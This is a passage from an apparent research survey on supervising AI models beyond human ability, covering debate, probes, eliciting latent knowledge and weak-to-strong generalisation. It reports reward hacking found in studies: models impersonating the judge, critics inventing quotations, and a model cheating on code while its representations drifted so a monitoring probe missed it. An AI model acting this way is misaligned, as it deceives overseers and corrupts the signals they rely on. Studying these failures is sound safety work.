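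This matters for opaque cues because debate is best supported where the supervisor lacks a fact that someone can quote, and less well supported where the supervisor has all the data but can't interpret it, like a patient looking at her own X-ray. Shah and colleagues mention a study in which language models debated about code before people with no coding experience, with mostly negative results. They also cite the idea that debate is useful only if the judge has a minimum level of ability. Nobody has established whether people are above that level for the tasks that matter most.

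These experiments also differ from the theory. In the design Anthropic (2023) described, the judge weighs a single transcript of the whole debate instead of checking one claim at the end of a path. This makes the debate less brittle, but some questions take a great deal of work to resolve. Success or failure in such debates is therefore weak evidence of whether the theorem's protocol would work.

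### Debate as a source of rewards

A judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether a critic makes these rewards more accurate. A strong model proposed a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. Another copy of that model, acting as the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

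They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also checked a sample of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the solution itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
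| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge kept checking. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. A simpler instruction to the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points.

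Where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right solutions as before. Egashira and colleagues found with faulty markers that approving wrong work does more harm in training than rejecting right work. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no difference.

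Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these rewards, so their results don't show whether a model would learn to exploit them. Their critic was also free to agree with the proposer. In a forum discussion of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that this was a grader with extra help rather than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it wasn't adversarial.

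As a low-compute substitute for training, the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected those most likely to win the judge's approval. On a set of programming problems, when the judge had no critic to help it, selecting more heavily for its approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, but the main experiments had only 28 questions, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

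### A model trained by debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then ran the full training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and difficult mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout. The model took turns as Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

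Without Bob, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward continued to rise.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Slower learning may explain some of the stability, but it doesn't explain the higher peak. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

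In early debate runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it, and they cite another experiment in which a critic did this by raising spurious objections.

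Bob's instructions had little effect on what he learned. Some versions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but he stopped conceding because he was rewarded for defeating Alice. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

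In another test, the researchers used the right answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too erratic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, a critic can correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, even in mathematics, where the reasons can be written down. It would presumably do worse if it couldn't put its reasons into words at all.

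### Checking facts with an AI assistant

Debate experiments with AI judges don't show what help is best for a human rater. Jain and colleagues studied this with 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users. Human raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater did the same task by splitting the sentence into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, and reasoning to a verdict. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI rater's confidence.

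| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence cases going to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they could improve the result because the AI's confidence helped identify the sentences it was more likely to get wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. These sentences made up about 15% of the total, so handing them to people raised overall accuracy by 0.15 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold and measured the result on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

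They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement, including a short debate in which raters saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The debate didn't mislead raters either. The AI had no training in debating, and raters may have ignored the text because there was so much of it.

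Showing raters the AI's full reasoning and verdict helped a lot when the verdict was right, bringing their accuracy to 84–86%. When the verdict was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters, as did showing the verdict with a confidence score. These losses can cancel out the gains. For example, a rater might be right 70% of the time on her own but accept the AI's verdict without checking in half of all cases. She would then be right 85% of the time when the AI is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right in 60% of cases, her overall accuracy would be 65%, lower than if she worked alone.

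A rater who sees the AI's verdict can accept it without checking the sentence, and an explanation makes that feel safer. With a quotation, the rater still has to read it and compare it with the sentence, and it can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Accepting the verdict unchecked was particularly risky here because the raters only saw cases where the AI was unsure, and its verdict was wrong in about 40% of them.

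The benefit didn't last. By a later round, the same pool of people had become more practised, and their unaided individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. This is probably because the raters had become better at finding and weighing evidence themselves while the assistant had stayed the same, so it had less to add but its mistakes could still mislead them. Sending uncertain cases to people still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

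Raters from the earlier rounds could take part in the test that produced the 91.3% figure, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised their accuracy. Some of the two-point improvement over unaided raters may therefore come from practice rather than the quotations.

An AI's confidence can carry information that the AI can't explain. When its 50 attempts at a sentence disagree, the sentence goes to a person, even if no single attempt looks wrong. But this only works when the AI is unsure. The published figures imply that it made about 235 mistakes, about 110 of them among the 280 uncertain sentences. No person reviewed the other 125 or so, because the AI was confident about them, and they account for roughly three quarters of the errors that remained in the best version of the system.

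A model that has learned to exploit a predictable mistake by its supervisors may be just as confident, because it can expect the same answer to win approval every time. Jain and colleagues also had to rely on careful human raters for the correct labels. If a sentence misled those raters too, the study would count the mistake as correct.

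## Reading what a model knows or making it state what it learned

A person, critic or debating opponent who sees only a model's outputs can easily miss a mistake the model states confidently. But the model may have information that its outputs leave out. Researchers have tried to write that information down in a form people can use, and to read it from the model's internal activations. People can test these methods only on questions whose answers they already know, so the methods' value for supervision depends on how well they work on other questions.

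### Instructions for recognising a husky

Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way of writing down what a model could learn from data. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using photographs of dogs.

Some people have to label photographs of dogs by breed, but they don't know the breeds and have no guidebook. They have a labelled collection in which every husky happens to stand on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. As with the cows in fields, a network trained on the labelled collection might rely on the background and learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". People would favour a rule about the dog, because they know that a breed's name refers to the animal and not to the ground under it.

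Learning the prior makes use of this preference. It searches for a text Z, here a set of labelling instructions, with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over the labelled photographs,

where x is a photograph and y is its label. Prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the instructions before considering the labelled photographs. The function f gives the probability that she would assign to the label if she took the instructions as given. People can't judge every candidate text and every photograph, so the developer trains models to predict both judgements. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the developer updates the models.

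Suppose one text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another describes it as any dog in a picture with a white lower half. If a person following either text gives each husky's correct label a probability of 0.9, and the texts do equally well on the other breeds, the log probabilities of the correct labels add up to the same total for both. If she finds the first description 1,000 times as plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the search picks it.

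The prior counts only once, but the evidence from the photographs adds up. If white pixels were easier to recognise than a wolf-like face and gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, each husky photograph would add log(0.95/0.9), or about 0.054, in favour of the white-pixel rule. After 128 huskies, the total would outweigh the prior. The method therefore needs a good description that people can apply about as reliably as the shortcut. Enough evidence should overcome a person's doubts about a real regularity, so this isn't a defect in the formula.

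People then use the chosen instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and the developer trains a model on those labels to label the rest. People handle the change from snow to grass, so the model only has to label photographs of the same kind as those in its sample. This makes its labels good on average but doesn't rule out rare failures. A random sample of 10,000 cases has only about a 1% chance of including a kind of case that occurs once in a million.

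### Why a plausible explanation isn't enough

A developer could instead ask an ordinary classifier to explain its answers and reward explanations that people find plausible. The classifier might then choose "husky" because of snow in the photo but explain that the dog has pointed ears. A rater would accept this explanation, although the ears did not affect the choice.

In learning the prior, people have to use the instructions to produce the labels. If the instructions mentioned only pointed ears, people following them would also label German shepherds as huskies, and the instructions would fit the labelled photographs badly. The same instructions are also used for every photograph, so nobody can tailor them to make one answer look good.

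The method also makes imitation more useful. People answer with the help of everything in Z, so a model that imitates them can give answers they couldn't have given without it. A human simulator imitates what people would ordinarily conclude, so it reproduces their ignorance about hard cases.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a related method on a small scale, with hypotheses written in ordinary language. It fits a prior over these hypotheses to people's judgements, and translates each hypothesis into Python to calculate how well it explains the data. Knowledge that fits into a program of this kind is much easier to state than everything a large network has learned.

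Learning the prior needs correct labels, but they can be for a different question from the one people want answered. In the SmartVault, the developer could use the sensor recordings, which accurately record what the sensors showed even if a thief has tampered with the sensors. A text that explained these recordings might describe how the thief fooled the camera. People who accepted that text could then work out whether the diamond was still there, even if no one had labelled such a case.

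### When nobody can judge the instructions

This depends on people being able to judge Z. Barnes describes the method as more a research proposal than an algorithm, and considers the form of Z a core difficulty. A text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long. Searching for such a text is also hard, because ordinary training methods adjust a network's numbers and can't be applied directly to words. And it isn't clear how written instructions could convey what a model knows about protein folding.

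A long text is easier to use than to judge. Someone labelling a photograph of a husky needs only the passages about wolf-like dogs, and an AI assistant or a debate could help her find them. But to estimate Prior(Z), she has to consider the whole text, including passages that are plausible separately but contradict each other. A text of 10,000 pages has about 50 million pairs of pages that could contradict each other, and debaters could point out only the contradictions they can find. The search for Z will also tend to select texts whose plausibility people overestimate, just as training a model against a reward model teaches it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

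Barnes also considers making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use a part without knowing how it works. If Z were only text, a blind person labelling photographs would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel, but she could easily use a network's detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats.

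The notes might be wrong. If a note described the snow detector as a husky detector, the network would predict the labels in the original collection just as well. A person could reject that note if she saw that snow alone triggered "husky", without ears or fur. But if the network detects card fraud from thousands of slight correlations, an accurate note on each part might be "raises the odds of fraud slightly", and she couldn't judge whether that was plausible.

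### Proposals for an honest reporter

The SmartVault report left open how to train a reporter that translates what the predictor represents instead of simulating a person. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. A proposal won if it dealt with every counterexample the Center had already listed. The Center then gave a new counterexample for each main family of winning proposals.

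| Proposal | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help another AI | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in answers that nobody can check, such as ones about the far side of the moon |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little | A person's opinion can flip suddenly when the truth has barely changed | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |
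| Penalise the reporter for using many of the predictor's activations | A simulator needs to know everything the person observes | Predicting a person's belief sometimes takes fewer activations than finding the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually better predictors | A small update should preserve honesty | A better predictor may start to represent the world in an entirely new way |

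The second proposal relies on an example in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The thief makes ten attempts, raising the screen faster each time, and only the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. What happens to the diamond hardly differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a translator's answers hardly differ either, while a simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe".

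Another suggestion was to train on the verdicts of increasingly careful judges and extrapolate towards the truth. This could still produce a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person. The Center doubts that labelling each verdict with the judge's level of care would help, because a model may behave badly when given a level that never occurred in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, training them on a range of oversight quality and then asking for the answer of an ideal evaluator. If the training data contain only levels one to five, the developer has no labels to check the model's answers at level ten.

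The Center acknowledges that some of the counterexamples need extra pessimistic assumptions. A proposal that fails in the worst case might still work on most real models.

### Probes trained on easy questions

Training a probe is simpler than training a reporter. While a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In supervised training, the developer leaves the model unchanged and chooses the weights that best separate statements people labelled true from those they labelled false.

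A probe of this kind might only detect what the model is about to output. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. In one task, Bob accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

Probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Bob's labels separated true from false statements with an average AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, while one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best method for training probes on the easy questions closed 75% of this gap. The models therefore still represented much of the truth when they gave Bob's wrong answers.

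Mallen and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector that flags activations unlike those the model normally has on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. A supervisor can use such a detector to decide which outputs to check more closely, though it can't supply the right answer.

The test is relevant because supervisors often have correct labels for easy questions but none for hard ones. However, the models had acquired most of their knowledge before light further training taught them Bob's errors. The truth might be harder to extract from a model trained for a long time on mistaken approval. The experiment also could distinguish the truth from the model's output, but not from what a person would believe.

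The way answers are labelled can affect how well a probe works, even when everyone agrees about the truth. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) studied probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. Their performance depended strongly on how researchers had prompted the model and graded its answers. Probes trained on grades from an AI judge performed better than those trained on grades from word matching.

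### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers give the model the question followed by "Yes", and then the question followed by "No", and record its activations each time. They do this for many questions and subtract the average activation of each group, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. They then train a probe to give probabilities p(yes) and p(no) to the two versions, choosing its weights to minimise the average of

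[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The most encouraging result came from a prompt full of wrong answers, which reduced one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the method's accuracy. The loss measures only consistency, so it can't be used to tell a set of answers from the same set with every answer reversed. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of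 the two was more accurate, though they also suggested a way to choose without labels.

Many other properties are as consistent as truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 if the question has an even number of words, and the reverse if the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

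The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or even that a simple weighted sum could count words, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

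In a more realistic version, the prompt gave a character's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, the prompt described only the character's general attitude, but almost half the probes still learned the character's opinion on the relevant topic. This resembles the worry about the human simulator, since a model that represents a character's opinion may also represent its supervisor's. Two standard methods for finding the most prominent pattern in data behaved much like contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the consistency rule in contrast-consistent search contributes little.

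### What happens when truth isn't the most prominent feature

One possible fix is to remove the more prominent features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately, so that differences between clusters no longer dominate. This could help when the truth is the next most prominent feature, but a developer without labels can't tell when to stop removing features.

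Another method asks the model for labels that are logically consistent and that help it predict each label from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested it on a gender-prediction task where people's labels were only 60% accurate. The method drew out more of the model's ability than prompting it with those labels did, so it can get a model to do better than its supervisors without their corrections. But when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing about the poems would lead a model to that definition.

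In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for failures more systematically. They compared methods that use no labels with methods that use labels only for an easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. They applied both to harder material and checked the results against correct answers the methods had not used.

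When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. People can see all these features and could check for them. A feature that people couldn't see might mislead a probe just as much, and nobody would know to look for it.

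The methods also had trouble ranking malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. Only a probe trained on the number comparisons exceeded an AUC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, the methods were about equally confident about both, though only the mathematics had correct answers.

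Combining several probes or mixing the two kinds of training helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried the clustering repair in a smaller test and didn't think it changed their conclusions. Some of their datasets were artificial, and they didn't test every method, so a better one may exist. A developer who needs such a method has no labels that would reveal its failure, so a probe meant to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people don't notice, for example, could fail for a long time before anyone found out.

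### Features as rewards

A probe takes very little compute to run, so a developer can use it to supply rewards during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims in long answers.

They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and check them with web searches. From these labels they trained one probe to locate claims in the text and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the system asked Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes, trained on Gemini's judgments of such responses, scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores became part of the reward.

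Gemma could have learned to alter its activations so that the probes gave high scores to bad corrections. To prevent this, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. They also multiplied each score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so that nonsense that a probe happened to score highly would receive little reward.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of this reduction depended on the probes running while the model wrote.

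| Source of the reduction | Share of the original false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 points |
| Corrections placed in the text made later claims more accurate | 35 points |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the claims themselves | 13 points |

The original model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text. These figures don't mean that training removed 58% of the errors from Gemma's own writing. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by avoiding claims, and its scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

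Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000. The probes were also nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own stated scores at choosing successful corrections from 256 candidates. Gemma's activations thus contained information about quality that Gemma didn't express when asked for a score. Some of the probes' advantage may come from the labels, though, since the probes, unlike Gemma, had learned Gemini's standards.

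The method still needed an expensive judge that could find the right answer. If Gemini had predictably misjudged certain claims, the probes could have learned the same mistakes, and Gemini's final grading would have counted them as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to reduce this risk. For claims that neither Gemini nor a web search could settle, the developer would have to hope that a probe trained on checkable claims was still accurate.

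Later results on using probes in training are less favourable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a small language model whenever a probe detected cheating on programming tasks. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. It began with forms of cheating that the probe already missed, and later its internal representations shifted so that the probe missed more. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model should prevent this shift, but the probe would still miss the forms of cheating it missed from the start.

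Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that made random errors. These monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and AI judges that were equally or more accurate. As with human raters, predictable errors did more harm than random ones. Probes trained on examples from the same programming tasks worked much better, but someone has to recognise the cheating to collect such examples.

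### Removing a cue by inspecting features

People who can't tell which answers are right may still be able to tell which considerations are irrelevant. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such judgments to correct a classifier that had learned a shortcut.

The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier that looked only at gender would have labelled every training example correctly, so, as in the husky problem, no one could tell from the labels whether it had learned profession or gender.

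To see what the classifier had learned, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. The researchers found 67 that influenced the classifier's decisions and read the texts in which each was most active. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

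| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy if scored on gender | Accuracy on profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the same skewed data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data with correct labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the middle column. The corrected classifier came close to that, and it predicted profession as accurately overall as one trained on balanced data. The correction required no correctly labeled biographies of male nurses. This is better evidence than the probes provide that a method can work without informative labels, but the underlying language model had only 70 million parameters, and the researchers knew what the shortcut was because they had built it themselves.

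Later studies improved the tools but used an easier test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated the removal on a 2-billion-parameter model and replaced human inspection with an AI judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%. Both studies found the features by using information about the unwanted attribute, and a supervisor who didn't suspect a shortcut wouldn't have that information.

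Inspection also misses some of a model's computation. The autoencoders in the 2024 experiment failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in activations, and a cue could remain in that part. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a related problem in image classifiers, where a cue's influence spreads as the image passes through the network. Removing the cue at a late stage may not change the decision it produced.

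People also have to recognise a feature before they can call it irrelevant. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), crowd workers looked at heat maps showing which parts of photographs activated a feature, and judged that 160 of 1,160 features responded to the background or a separate object. The paper warns that this approach might miss signals such as race or gender that aren't in any particular part of the picture. Someone inspecting a feature that detected race in chest X-rays might see only ordinary X-rays, with nothing to suggest what they had in common. Removing every feature people don't understand might also remove useful ones, such as those that detect signs in a heart recording that a patient is at risk of sudden death.

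## Relying on generalisation, checkable tasks and limits on optimisation

A developer who can't read the information inside a model may still get good work from it if the model generalises well from feedback that is partly wrong or covers only easy cases. The developer can also choose tasks whose results a computer can check, or limit how far the model optimises a mistaken reward.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

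Suppose a medical student labels X-rays by whether they show a fracture, and is right 70% of the time. An experienced radiologist who saw only the X-rays and the labels would soon guess that the labels were about fractures, and could then label new X-rays more accurately than the student. She learns nothing about fractures from the labels, only which question to answer. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the same effect in AI models, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

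At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out how good the large model could have been, they also trained it on the correct answers, and called the result the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

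PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student is right 72% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 missing percentage points. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1.

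| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 0.5 when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | A bonus for confidence, which raised it to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the student was only somewhat stronger | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers | About 0.1 | Extra training on the conversations without their ratings |

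The confidence bonus rewards the student for assigning high confidence to its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. It helped most when the student was far stronger than the supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with it, presumably because their answers were less reliable.

The last row has the worst result and is the most relevant to RLHF, which depends on a reward model that predicts ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further methods.

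### Which mistakes the student copies

With unlimited data, a student trained to match its supervisor's labels should match them perfectly, mistakes included, and PGR would fall to zero. In the OpenAI experiments, students copied some of the mistakes, often agreeing with the supervisor on more questions than it got right. For example, if a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 70%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%.

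When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the best point would have added about 0.15 to PGR, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because a language model may be much better at predicting human mistakes than a small model's mistakes. The large models had probably also been trained on text in which people discussed many of the test topics, and knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer image model that had learned without labels. The newer model still did much better than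 AlexNet.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several theoretical explanations for why a student outperforms its teacher. They assume that the student has greater capacity, that training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. In the last two cases, the student does better because the penalty or early stopping keeps it from fitting the teacher's labels too closely.

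A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful it is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that usefulness depends on which of the supervisor's errors pass to the student, so a less accurate supervisor can be the better one. Suppose one supervisor is right about 80% of X-rays but always wrong about those from one particular machine, while another is right about 70% and makes its mistakes at random. With enough labels, a student could learn from the second supervisor to be almost always right, but the first would teach it to misread every image from that machine. Mistakes about opaque cues are likely to resemble the first supervisor's, because people who can't see a cue tend to go wrong in the same cases.

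### Filtering the labels

A developer might try to remove wrong labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to use a teacher model's internal activations to estimate whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. They kept only the labels with the highest estimated chance of being correct. In one experiment, they used labels from Alibaba's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to train the 14-billion-parameter version to answer multiple-choice questions on science and everyday situations.

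| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen labels from the teacher | 86.0% |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0% |

Filtering did as well as correct answers here. Across eight students, it was significantly worse in two cases and better in one.

These figures also show that PGR can be misleading. The untrained student would score (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6), or 0.78, without having learned anything from the teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring progress from the untrained student. On that scale, training on the unfiltered labels produced 87% of the possible improvement, and training on the filtered ones produced 101%.

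The filter needs correct answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the teacher's activations, so developers can't apply it directly to a human supervisor. They could instead train a filter on signals such as how long a rater took, but a rater who is confidently wrong might give no sign of the error.

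### AI researchers at work on the problem

In later work, AI agents looked for better training methods themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

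One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to look for a truth-like direction in the strong model's activations. It then gave more weight to the weak model's labels that agreed with that direction. Another method estimated how the weak model's error rate varied from case to case and corrected the labels accordingly.

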